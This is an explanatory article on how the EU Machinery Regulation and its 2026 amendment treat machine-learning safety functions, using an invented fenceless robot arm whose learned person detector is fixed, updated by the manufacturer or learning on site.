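# Machinery safety law and machines that learn: whether conformity assessment can cover behaviour that changes after sale

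## How a machine is certified in Europe, and what learning changes

Machinery safety law in the European Union sets out what a manufacturer must show about a machine before selling it. The law covers nearly anything with a drive system and a moving part that serves a specific application, such as lathes, forklifts, packaging lines and industrial robots. Cars, aircraft and most household appliances have their own laws. The current statute is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Parliament and Council adopted it in June 2023, and it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, lawmakers wanted the new text to deal better with recent technology, including autonomous mobile robots and AI modules that ensure safety functions.

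The European Union amended the Machinery Regulation again before it had begun to apply. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It takes machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and has the Commission write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. In the recitals, the EU gave possible overlap between the two laws as one reason.

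The scheme focuses on one moment, when the machine first goes on sale or into use. This works well enough for a lathe, because its parts wear but it does not acquire new ways of moving. When a machine runs on a model trained from data, however, nobody has written down the rules that govern its behaviour, and in some designs those rules can change after the sale.

The example throughout is an invented but fairly ordinary machine, a robot arm that lifts castings off a conveyor and sets them on a bench. It shares the floor with workers and has no fence around it. An overhead camera sends images to a detector, a program that its developer trained on many labelled images of people and of empty floor instead of coding a description of what a person looks like. The arm slows when the detector registers someone approaching and stops if the person comes closer still.

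### From risk assessment to CE marking

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment, following the steps in Annex III to the Regulation. It defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the possible injury, and decides whether the risk needs reducing. If so, it reduces the risk and repeats the process if necessary. For the robot arm, the manufacturer would define the area the arm can reach and take into account that workers in a hurry will cut across it. The hazards include a blow from the arm, a hand crushed against the bench and a casting that slips from the gripper.

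Risk reduction follows a fixed order. The manufacturer first removes the hazard or reduces it by design, for instance with a lighter arm or a lower top speed. It then adds protective measures against the remaining risk, such as guards or, here, the camera detector. It may rely on warnings, training and protective equipment only for the risk left after both steps. The detector is needed because the designer could not make the arm harmless and still have it move castings at a useful pace.

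The manufacturer collects the evidence in the technical documentation, or technical file. It then carries out the conformity assessment, or has someone else do so, to show that the machine meets the legal requirements. If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. Finally, it must affix the CE marking before the machine goes on the market. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, and no public authority needs to have examined the machine beforehand, although buyers sometimes mistake the marking for government approval.

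Some of the manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. The manufacturer must keep the technical file and the declaration available to the authorities for at least ten years, and the authorities can demand the source code or programming logic in the file if they need it to check compliance. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not conform must correct, withdraw or recall it. This last duty is strict, but in practice it depends on somebody noticing the problem.

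### Requirements, standards and outside assessors

A machine is assessed against the essential requirements, the binding health and safety provisions in Annex III. They mostly describe results. For example, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may interfere with stopping it. The engineer decides details such as the thickness of a steel plate or the speed of a camera. A requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to reach an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. This concession matters little for most machinery, but it could matter more for a learned detector, since nobody knows how to build one that never makes a mistake.

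Technical standards turn these objectives into instructions. *Standards and Safety* (Dassa, 2026), an overview from the physics laboratory CERN, uses the example of pressure equipment, which comes under a related law with the same structure. The European standard for ordinary pressure vessels runs to more than 1,200 pages and covers design, choice of materials, welding, inspection and testing. It is a harmonised standard, meaning that the Commission has published its reference in the Union's Official Journal. A maker who follows it need not separately prove that the vessel meets the essential requirements the standard covers. Makers may use other standards, but they must then supply that proof. CERN had a small carbon dioxide vessel whose body came from material made to harmonised standards, but whose domed ends followed an American standard, so the engineers had to write a separate appraisal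 of the material in the ends.

Lawyers call this advantage the presumption of conformity, and under the Machinery Regulation it extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a robot standard covered brakes and wiring but not learned detectors, the maker of the example arm could rely on the presumption for the brakes and wiring, but would have to show without the standard's help that the detector conforms. This is close to the current situation, because EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that there were not yet any harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, the amending text signed in July and published by the Council of the EU allows manufacturers to rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act.

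For some machines the manufacturer's own word is not enough, and a notified body comes in. This is an independent organisation, designated by a member state, that carries out conformity assessments for a fee. The Regulation offers four procedures, which engineers know by the letters of their modules:

- Internal production control (module A) is self-assessment: the manufacturer does everything itself.
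- In EU type-examination (module B, followed by module C), a notified body examines a design once, and the manufacturer ensures that every unit it builds matches that design.
- In full quality assurance (module H), a notified body approves and then monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, building and testing its machines.
- In unit verification (module G), a notified body examines the individual machine.

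The choice among them depends on Annex I, a list of machine categories in two parts. A machine in Part A needs a notified body. The manufacturer can self-assess a machine in Part B if it has followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Machines not on the list go through self-assessment. If one of the last three procedures was used, a notified body's identification number follows the CE marking on the machine. Whether the robot arm belongs in Part A depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the Regulation uses for certain machine-learning systems but does not define.

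### Safety functions and performance levels

The law treats a robot's learned models differently depending on whether they perform a safety function, which the European Union defines as a function that fulfils a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Suppose the arm has a second learned model, which looks at each casting and chooses where to grip it as part of the arm's ordinary task. If it chooses badly, the casting may slip, and the designer has to address that hazard with a protective measure such as a tray or a keep-out zone. The camera detector performs a safety function because it is itself the protective measure. If it fails, the arm continues at full speed toward a person, and there may be no other protection.

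Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a similar case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece on the July amendment. They imagine a forklift with an AI system that is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. A co-worker walks out unexpectedly from behind some boxes, the software does not detect the person, and the truck does not brake. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the fault lay with the sensors or the training data.

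Engineers can measure the reliability of conventional safety functions using ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. It grades these parts by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). According to the standard's definition, quoted by the control-equipment maker IDEC, a performance level specifies the ability of those parts "to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions". Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure counts as dangerous if it can leave the safety function unable to work, whether or not anyone is hurt. The 2023 edition calls the rate of these failures the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFH, according to *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), published by the German accident insurers' organisation DGUV.

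Only the top three levels matter for what follows. The hourly rates below come from the 2006 edition, as given in *PL (Performance Level)*, a reference page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence. The right-hand column converts them into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| c | from 1 in 1,000,000 up to 3 in 1,000,000 | about 38 to 114 years |
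| d | from 1 in 10,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000,000 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | from 1 in 100,000,000 up to 1 in 10,000,000 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The spans of years are much longer than the fifteen years a factory will keep a machine, so they are easier to understand across a fleet. A thousand arms running day and night would together have about nine dangerous failures a year at the weak end of level d, and about one at the weak end of level e.

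Engineers calculate such figures from failure data for the relays, sensors and processors, from how one channel backs up another, and from the share of faults the system can detect in itself. This works because these parts fail by breaking, at measured rates. A learned detector can also fail when nothing is broken, which the calculation was not designed to cover. The camera and processor can work, and the program can run exactly as installed, yet the detector can output "empty floor" for an image of a crouching worker in a grey coat. The forklift in Ståhl and Romani's story may have had no broken part. The performance level of the arm's hardware, however high, does not measure how often the detector overlooks a person.

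### Three kinds of change after sale

It is hard to say how common such machines are. *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI systems with physical bodies (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), lists robots that deliver packages, patrol public spaces and help in care homes. But it describes many existing industrial robots as lacking autonomy, and the newest learned models as "only slowly being paired" with sufficiently advanced hardware. That assessment dates from September 2025 and may be out of date, since the field changes quickly. By August 2026, EUROGIP was citing collision-avoidance devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples of AI that a machine may contain, but it gave no figures for how many machines contain them.

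It matters a great deal for certification when a machine learns and who controls the learning. The example arm therefore comes in three variants, which are identical on the day of sale.

In the first, the detector is a fixed model. The manufacturer trains it, tests it and freezes its parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Learning is used only to produce the software. Every arm of the type leaves the factory with the same file and keeps it, so the detector that an assessor examined is the one still running ten years later. The detector's error rate can still change because its surroundings do. If the employer switches to dark overalls, the lamps dim or the camera lens collects oil, the model may miss people it would once have detected. A light sensor gathering dust has a similar problem, but for a trained detector it is harder to anticipate which changes will matter.

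In the second variant, the manufacturer updates the model after sale. Suppose customers report that the detector performs poorly on people carrying large boxes. The manufacturer collects more images, trains a new version and installs it on arms already in use, eight months after their sale. Between updates the model is as fixed as in the first variant, and somebody can test each dated version before release. But a new version that does better on people with boxes may unintentionally do worse on people kneeling, so the evidence for the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. This variant also includes arms that send images back to the manufacturer for central retraining, because the manufacturer still decides what to install and when.

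On-site learning, the third variant, removes that decision. The arm adjusts its own detector using images from the floor where it works, or alters a setting such as the distance at which it begins to slow down. This can be useful, since a detector that adapts to the local light and clothing might well miss fewer people. But two arms from the same batch will hold different models within weeks, and neither model will necessarily match anything the manufacturer or a notified body has tested. There is no release, version number or pause for checking unless the designer builds one in. Perlo and colleagues were referring to systems of this sort when they wrote that high autonomy and continuous learning "challenge existing safety testing and assurance paradigms".

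Each of these three cases can apply to the part of a machine that does the work or to the part that protects people. An arm whose gripping model learns on site while its detector stays fixed is far easier to assess than one whose detector learns while its gripping model stays fixed. But the two parts can interact. If the model that controls the arm's movements learns to swing castings faster, the arm needs more distance to stop, and the unchanged detector may signal too late, even though someone assessing it alone would find nothing wrong with it.

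## What the Machinery Regulation requires of machines that learn

The European Commission proposed the new law in April 2021 partly because it was concerned that manufacturers could not fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) listed this among five gaps in how the old directive covered new technology. The other four involved robots that work beside people, connected machinery, software updates that change a machine's behaviour after sale, and machines without a driver.

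A learned system is harder to assess than ordinary software because the assessor has to predict what it will do even though nobody wrote the rules it follows. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), who work for two German occupational safety bodies, describe the difficulties in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*. Designers of complex systems such as neural networks often cannot explain why a system behaved as it did, even afterwards. The training data contain only some of the inputs the system could receive, so nobody can reliably rule out a wrong decision on the others. These difficulties apply even to a model that never changes after sale. If the model keeps learning, the assessor also has to predict how it will change.

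The rules on learning are largely precautionary, because there was little evidence of injuries. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study behind the proposal, reports that nobody tracked accidents with industrial robots at EU level, and that most stakeholders in an earlier evaluation thought the directive took new technology into account to a moderate or large extent.

### Hazards foreseeable at the time of sale

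The lawmakers' main response was to extend the risk assessment to cover the machine's later life. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires the manufacturer to include hazards that might arise after sale, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour or logic (Annex III, Part B, point 1). The provision concerns machines designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", another phrase the Regulation does not define. An arm that picks up castings and adjusts its own speed would presumably qualify.

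The manufacturer of the arm with on-site learning intends its detector to adapt to the local light. On a floor where people seldom walk past, the detector will receive thousands of images of empty concrete and very few of workers. An engineer can foresee that it may get worse at detecting people, so this hazard belongs in the risk assessment. It is less clear whether the assessment must also cover the possibility that the detector starts to treat orange overalls as part of an orange conveyor. The manufacturer did not intend this result and may not have thought of it, so a narrow reading of "intended evolution" would leave the hazard out. The manufacturer would still have a more general duty under section 1.1.2 to take protective measures that aim to eliminate any risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime.

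The signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) states in its recitals that the risk assessment should also address software updates foreseen at the time of sale. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not binding. But the binding definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, so section 1.1.2 covers planned updates as well. If the maker of the arm already knows that it will retrain the detector every year, it should assess the risks of retraining before it sells the first arm.

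### What the machine may change

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, contains most of the detailed rules, some of which apply whether or not a machine learns. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation, and the ban expressly includes the machine's learning phase. The section later repeats the ban and adds that parameters must not change "in an uncontrolled way" if this could be hazardous.

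Suppose the risk assessment shows that the arm must begin to slow when a person is two metres away. An arm that learns on site is then allowed to start slowing at two and a half metres in an aisle where people walk fast, and later return to two. It must not learn to wait until the person is one and a half metres away, even if waiting would let it move more castings and it has never hit anyone. The manufacturer can enforce this with a line of ordinary code that rejects any distance below two metres.

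There is no equivalent line of code for the detector. It may have millions of parameters, and none of them corresponds to the share of people it misses, so somebody has to test a changed detector to find out whether it has become worse. The ban covers both the distance setting and the detector, but the manufacturer can show compliance far more easily for the distance setting.

The ban covers changes by the machine and by operators, but does not mention changes by the manufacturer. For the arm with manufacturer updates, a new version of the detector therefore does not breach the ban merely by being new, although it must meet all the other requirements. Annex III defines operators to include people who install, adjust or maintain a machine, so a technician who shortens the slowing distance during a service visit would probably come under the ban, even if the manufacturer employs the technician.

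Manufacturers of self-evolving machines must also design the control system so that it does not cause the machine to perform actions beyond its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer sets these limits, and the machine may learn new actions within them. The arm may, for example, learn a better grip or a more efficient order for the castings, but not to reach across the aisle and unload a second conveyor. The rule fits the machines that lawmakers described in the recitals, which work on defined tasks in a structured environment but can "learn to perform new actions".

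The boundary does not limit speed, so an arm that learns to swing its castings faster stays within it, even though it needs more distance to stop. The ban on hazardous modifications would apply here, as would a requirement that protective devices "remain fully effective or give a stop command". The manufacturer needs to cap the speed or make sure the detector reacts earlier as the arm gets faster.

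The Regulation also requires that the machine can be corrected at all times to maintain its inherent safety. It does not specify who makes the correction or how. A sensible design would let staff restore earlier versions of the model and switch the learning off. If the arm overwrites its detector every night and keeps no copies, it is hard to see how anyone could correct it reliably.

### Records of decisions and software

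A self-evolving machine must be able to record data on how its software-based safety systems make decisions, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. A separate log must cover interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. This log must run for five years after each upload and is also required for conventional control systems.

In Ståhl and Romani's story, nobody could establish why the forklift had failed to brake. If the truck's system counted as self-evolving, the one-year record might show whether the software had detected the co-worker. However, both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and section 1.2.1 gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them.

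The section also does not specify which data the machine must record. The arm could store every camera image, or only the detector's output and the time. If the only entry at the moment of an accident is "empty floor", an investigator can tell that the detector failed, but not whether the cause was dirt on the lens, an unusual posture or a change in the model. Storing only the output and the time would be much cheaper, and manufacturers may well choose to do so unless a standard or an assessor requires more.

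Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, fills some of the gaps. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. For the arm with on-site learning, these data plausibly include the images it learns from, since anyone who can tamper with the images can eventually alter the detector. The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs for safe operation, and must collect evidence of any change, legitimate or not, to its software or configuration.

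These duties are easy to meet for a dated manufacturer update but harder to meet for on-site learning. A model that adjusts its own parameters probably does not "upload" anything, so the five-year log may not apply to such changes. The duty to collect evidence of modifications still seems to apply. A version number from the day of sale would no longer identify a detector that has changed every night since, so the maker would probably need to make the arm save and label each new state.

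### Informing workers and authorities

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". The arm could show what it is going to do fairly simply, by projecting its next path onto the floor. Explaining why is harder, since the designers of a neural network may not know the reason themselves. A worker at the bench probably needs only a practical explanation, for instance that the arm has paused because someone is in the aisle. The section also covers responding to people through words, gestures or facial expressions, which is more relevant to a care robot than to an arm that lifts castings. For machines that share a space with people, section 1.3.7 also covers the psychological stress of working with them. An arm that moves differently every week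 could be tiring to work beside even if it never touches anyone.

If the manufacturer puts the arm on a base that drives itself between benches, the rules for autonomous mobile machinery also apply, whether or not the base uses machine learning. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must operate in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both. A steering failure must not affect safety. The manufacturer must also consider collisions on the way to the charging station, and describe the intended travel area and danger zones in the instructions.

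Where relevant, such a machine has a remote supervisor. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. This function must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations. The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and only with a direct or indirect view of the area and with the protective devices working. Even with a supervisor, the machine must carry out its safety functions by itself. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the supervisor to notice people whom a learned detector on the mobile base misses.

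The authorities get their information mainly from the technical file under Annex IV, including any source code that they demand. The European Union defines source code as the installed version of the software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans". That definition fits the program around the detector well enough, but not the detector's learned parameters, which no human can usefully read. More helpfully, if sensor data control safety-related operations, Annex IV requires the file to describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes. An inspector could use this description to find out, for example, whether the training images included anyone crouching.

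### When a notified body is mandatory

Annex I, Part A lists six categories that always need a notified body. Item 5 covers safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. Manufacturers sell such components separately, so a camera detector in its own housing could be one. Item 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body would examine the arm's detector and the maker itself would assess the brakes and gripper. According to the recitals, if the maker bought a detector that a notified body had already assessed, the arm would not need outside assessment just because it contained that detector.

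A separate protective device that detects people belongs in Part B if it has no self-evolving behaviour, so its maker can self-assess if it follows the harmonised standards for that type of product. If the detector does have self-evolving behaviour, a notified body would have to assess it even if a harmonised standard were published and the manufacturer followed it in full.

Member states disagreed about this during the negotiations. The Commission wanted to remove self-assessment for all high-risk machinery. Sweden argued in the Council of the EU's *Machinery Regulation, 2021/0105 (COD) Annexes* (2022) for keeping the old directive's approach, under which even listed machinery needed an outside assessor only if its maker had not followed the relevant harmonised standards. The final text follows the Commission's approach in Part A and Sweden's in Part B.

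The recitals give data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for putting self-evolving safety systems on the list. These characteristics, in the lawmakers' view, might considerably increase both the probability and the severity of harm. Article 6(7) contains the general criteria that the Commission must apply when it changes the list. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition:

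- there are no harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission itself adopts) covering the relevant requirements;
- similar serious accidents keep occurring because of risks that remain after protective measures;
- manufacturers repeatedly misapply the standards, and market surveillance has not led to major improvement;
- there is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new categories or technologies.

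The first and last conditions fit learned safety functions, and the last is roughly the problem the Commission named in 2021. The last condition also makes the listing fairly durable. A harmonised standard would remove one ground for keeping these systems in Part A, but they would stay there as long as the methods of assessing them remained uncertain. If that uncertainty were also resolved, the Commission could move them to Part B by delegated act, a law it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission also has until August 2028 to transfer AI-specific safeguards into the Regulation by delegated act, as Ståhl and Romani note.

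Summaries often get these rules wrong. Part A applies only if a system both has self-evolving behaviour and ensures a safety function, so the learned model that chooses the arm's grip does not by itself trigger it. Yet Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, told manufacturers that a machine with AI or machine learning, "especially for anything safety-related", could no longer be self-assessed. A corrigendum moved the date the new law applies from 14 to 20 January 2027, but the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, gives the earlier date. Whether a fixed model has self-evolving behaviour is disputed, and another Intertek article (2025) favours considering a system's capability as well as when it learns.

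The words "ensuring safety functions" also leave room for judgment. The construction equipment association CECE wrote in its *Comments on the proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* that a camera that classifies objects and estimates their distance is not safety-related on its own, but may become so depending on its use. The maker of the arm could install a conventional laser scanner to stop the arm and present the learned camera as an extra that only sounds a warning. Mattiuzzo and colleagues accept a similar arrangement for a large machine tool that already has adequate guards and sensors, but they do not discuss how the warning affects operators. If workers stop looking because the camera usually warns them, its failure increases the risk, and a function whose failure can increase a risk is arguably a safety function.

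### The three arms under these rules

A fixed model does not breach the ban on hazardous modifications, because neither the machine nor an operator changes the detector. It is harder to meet the requirement that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If overlooking a worker counts as such an error, no learned detector can meet this requirement on its own, because it will eventually overlook somebody. The manufacturer could cite the principle that a design need only come as close to an objective as the state of the art allows. But an authority might reply that a laser scanner or a fence would have met the objective. The manufacturer would have a much better case if it could show that neither would work on that factory floor.

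Users must also be able to test the safety functions where applicable. Somebody could walk towards the arm each morning and check that it stops. This test is worth doing because it would reveal a failed camera, but it would show little about how the detector responds to a different person in different clothes.

For the arm with manufacturer updates, much depends on how specifically the maker must foresee changes, and the Regulation sets no minimum level of detail. A statement in the risk assessment that "the software will receive updates" identifies no hazard. A better plan would state that the maker will retrain the detector on people carrying boxes, that this may weaken its performance on people kneeling, and that the maker will release no version until it has passed tests for both. This plan is considerably easier to defend because Annex III refers to foreseeable hazards. Whether it also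 spares the maker a new conformity assessment depends on the definition of a substantial modification.

On-site learning is the most difficult case, and whether it can comply depends on which part of the arm learns. Mattiuzzo and colleagues compare two driverless transport vehicles that learn to navigate better while in use. The first prevents collisions with conventional sensors and conventionally programmed speed control, a design they considered compatible with the law under certain conditions. In the second, the speed control also learns, by a method nobody can interpret. They considered this design incompatible because no proven method could show that the risk remained acceptable. Their analysis covers the old directive and the 2021 draft, but the same distinction seems to apply under the final wording. An arm resembles the first vehicle if its gripping model learns behind fixed limits,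 and the second if its detector learns.

They also listed conditions for accepting the second vehicle. Its developers would need a recognised method for building the learned safety function, such as one from a harmonised standard, and a way to check the function's reliability. The function, including its learned part, would have to reach the required performance level. After each round of learning, a check would have to confirm that the limits from the risk assessment still held. This last condition is close to what section 1.2.1 now requires. The others depend on methods and standards, and EUROGIP had found no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation as of August 2026.

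Much of this depends on what counts as "hazardous". Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury but does not define a hazardous situation. On a strict reading, the machine may not make any change that could cause the detector to miss even one person it would previously have registered. No test can exclude that, so on-site learning in a safety function would be unlawful in practice. On a more lenient reading, the ban covers only changes that raise the risk above the level accepted in the risk assessment, the criterion Mattiuzzo and colleagues use. A detector that misses fewer people overall could then pass, but this would be arguable if it had become worse at detecting people who kneel.

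The text supports both readings. The strict reading would leave few lawful products for Part A and the one-year recording duty to cover, unless lawmakers had mainly fixed models in mind. On the other hand, the definition of substantial modification refers to "increasing an existing risk", so lawmakers evidently knew how to write a comparative test, and they did not use one in section 1.2.1. The lenient reading seems more workable, but a cautious manufacturer would not want to depend on it.

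A notified body will have to take a position on this for a learning detector before the arm goes on sale, but the manufacturer alone decides for a learning gripper, because the gripping model performs no safety function and falls outside Part A. This is true even if the gripper's faster movements cause the detector to stop the arm too late.

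## How the AI Act applied to machinery, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The European Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act together in April 2021, and for five years the plan was for learned safety functions to meet the requirements of both. Lawmakers dropped that plan in July 2026, before either law's rules on such systems had begun to apply to any machine. They left the subject to the Machinery Regulation, which does not yet contain most of the requirements the AI Act would have added.

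### High-risk under both laws

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as education or critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers AI in products that have their own safety law. For Article 6(1) to apply, the AI system must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment.

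For machines, the second condition depends on Annex I to the Machinery Regulation. The Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), which includes a UK government memorandum, explains that machines in either Part A or Part B meet the condition, even though Part B machines do not always need an outside assessor. A machine in neither part cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it contains AI.

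If the undefined phrase "self-evolving behaviour" covers a detector built into the robot arm, the arm needs a notified body and the detector is also a high-risk AI system. If the phrase does not cover fixed models, an arm with a fixed detector avoids both consequences. The amendment left an oddity in place, because the same fixed detector, sold separately as a protective device, would be a Part B product and high-risk.

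How the AI Act applies to a high-risk product depends on whether the product's safety law is listed in Section A or Section B of Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly under Section A laws, such as those on medical devices. Most of these duties do not apply directly under Section B laws, such as those on aircraft, and the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into each sector's own rules. Machinery law was the first entry in Section A.

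A machine subject to both laws needed only one assessment. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the maker of a Section A product follows the procedure in that product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. A notified body examining the arm's detector under the Machinery Regulation would have checked the training data and the accuracy figures in the same assessment.

### What the AI Act would have added

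Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for the system itself. Several overlap with the Machinery Regulation's rules on risk assessment, technical documentation and logs, but Article 10 goes further on data. It requires developers to use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria, and to look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. The Machinery Regulation only requires the manufacturer to describe its data in the technical file, where appropriate. If the detector's training images included hardly any crouching workers, that would be a defect under Article 10 even if no test had exposed it.

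Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by understanding its limitations and stopping it when necessary. This suits a system that ranks job applicants better than one that has a fraction of a second to stop an arm. If the detector misses somebody, the arm will probably reach them before a supervisor can react. Oversight would be more useful over weeks, for instance if staff noticed that the arm was stopping less often than before and switched off the learning.

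Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but gives no figure. Companies were unsure how to show that they had reached that level. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations preparing for the Act. One manufacturing firm said it could document its development process well enough, but did not know which methods of validating performance an assessor would accept.

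The fourth paragraph of Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Suppose the arm's detector labels its own images and learns from them overnight. If it labels a crouching worker as empty floor, training on that image makes the same mistake slightly more likely, even though nobody on the factory floor has done anything wrong. The Machinery Regulation bans the hazardous result but does not require designers to look for the feedback loop. This provision is probably the most useful part of the AI Act for on-site learning.

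The Act also requires the company that makes the system to have a quality management system (Article 17), which the Machinery Regulation requires only if the manufacturer chooses full quality assurance as its procedure. The company must also keep the system's logs (Article 19), collect data on how the system performs after sale, following a plan in the technical documentation (Article 72), and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). For the arm, monitoring might show that the detector performs worse in factories with yellow lighting. Incident reports would add less, because a "serious incident" under the Act is mainly one that leads to death, serious harm or major disruption. In Ståhl and Romani's forklift story, the driver brakes in time and nobody is hurt, so the manufacturer would probably not have had to report it.

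### The move to Section B

The machinery amendment came late in the legislative process. According to the UK memorandum, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI rules would not have amended the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the amendment as presented at short notice and long contentious. Parliament and Council negotiators reached agreement in early May 2026, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

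The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deletes machinery from Section A and adds it to Section B. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machines:

- Article 6(1), which decides whether a system is high-risk;
- Article 60a, a new provision under which member states may let manufacturers test AI-enabled products in real conditions, following a plan agreed with an authority;
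- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review.

Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, will apply once the EU has integrated the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but the requirements for those systems now have to come from the Machinery Regulation.

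The amendment obliges the Commission to add, by delegated act, health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must ensure that the "relevant requirements" in Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act "are reflected", with a level of protection consistent with that Act.

Under this wording, the Commission could copy Article 15(4) word for word, or decide that the existing ban on hazardous modifications already reflects it. Annex III sets requirements for how a machine is designed and built, but quality management and incident reporting concern what a company does, sometimes years after the sale. The Commission's new power covers only Annex III, so the Commission will have to express these duties as requirements for machinery, and it is not obvious how. The list of provisions to carry across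 does not include Article 43(4) of the AI Act, under which changes determined in advance do not need a new assessment.

### A narrower "safety component"

The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to Recital 7, the provider determines this purpose, and systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify. Going by the recital alone, a manufacturer could apparently take a system out of the high-risk class by describing it as a convenience.

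The binding articles do not go that far. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, and a new Article 6(1b) confirms that these count even if the system's purpose is automation. The arm's detector is a safety component on either test. A forklift's emergency braking is also one, though Ståhl and Romani fear that any further narrowing could exclude it.

The model that chooses the arm's grip is harder to classify. Its purpose is automation, so it fulfils no safety function. But if it chooses a bad grip and the casting falls and breaks somebody's foot, its failure has endangered health, and Article 6(1b) would make it a safety component. It would be high-risk only if the arm also required third-party assessment. An arm with a self-evolving detector does require it, though only for the detector. Read literally, Article 6(1) might then make the gripping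 model high-risk because of a different model in the same machine, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. The European Commission could settle this in the final version of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on which it consulted stakeholders.

The new wording in the AI Act matters for machinery because it determines which systems will have to meet the added requirements in Annex III. It does not affect who needs a notified body, because the Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a safety function, which the amendment did not change.

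### An arm sold in February 2027 and one sold in September 2028

The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products under Article 6(1) by a year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, which makes the separate effect of the move to Section B easy to misjudge. The table shows which law governs a learned detector in an arm of a new design, assuming the detector counts as high-risk.

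| Date of sale | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Machinery Regulation only | Machinery Regulation only |
| September 2027 | Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Machinery Regulation only |
| September 2028 | Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Machinery Regulation, including AI requirements if the Commission has added them |

An arm sold in February 2027 will be among the first covered by the Machinery Regulation, and its manufacturer must comply with Annex III as it stands. A notified body must examine the detector if it is self-evolving. Industry associations had asked the EU to postpone this obligation, but they dropped the request without explanation in the March 2026 version of their position paper, according to the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions.

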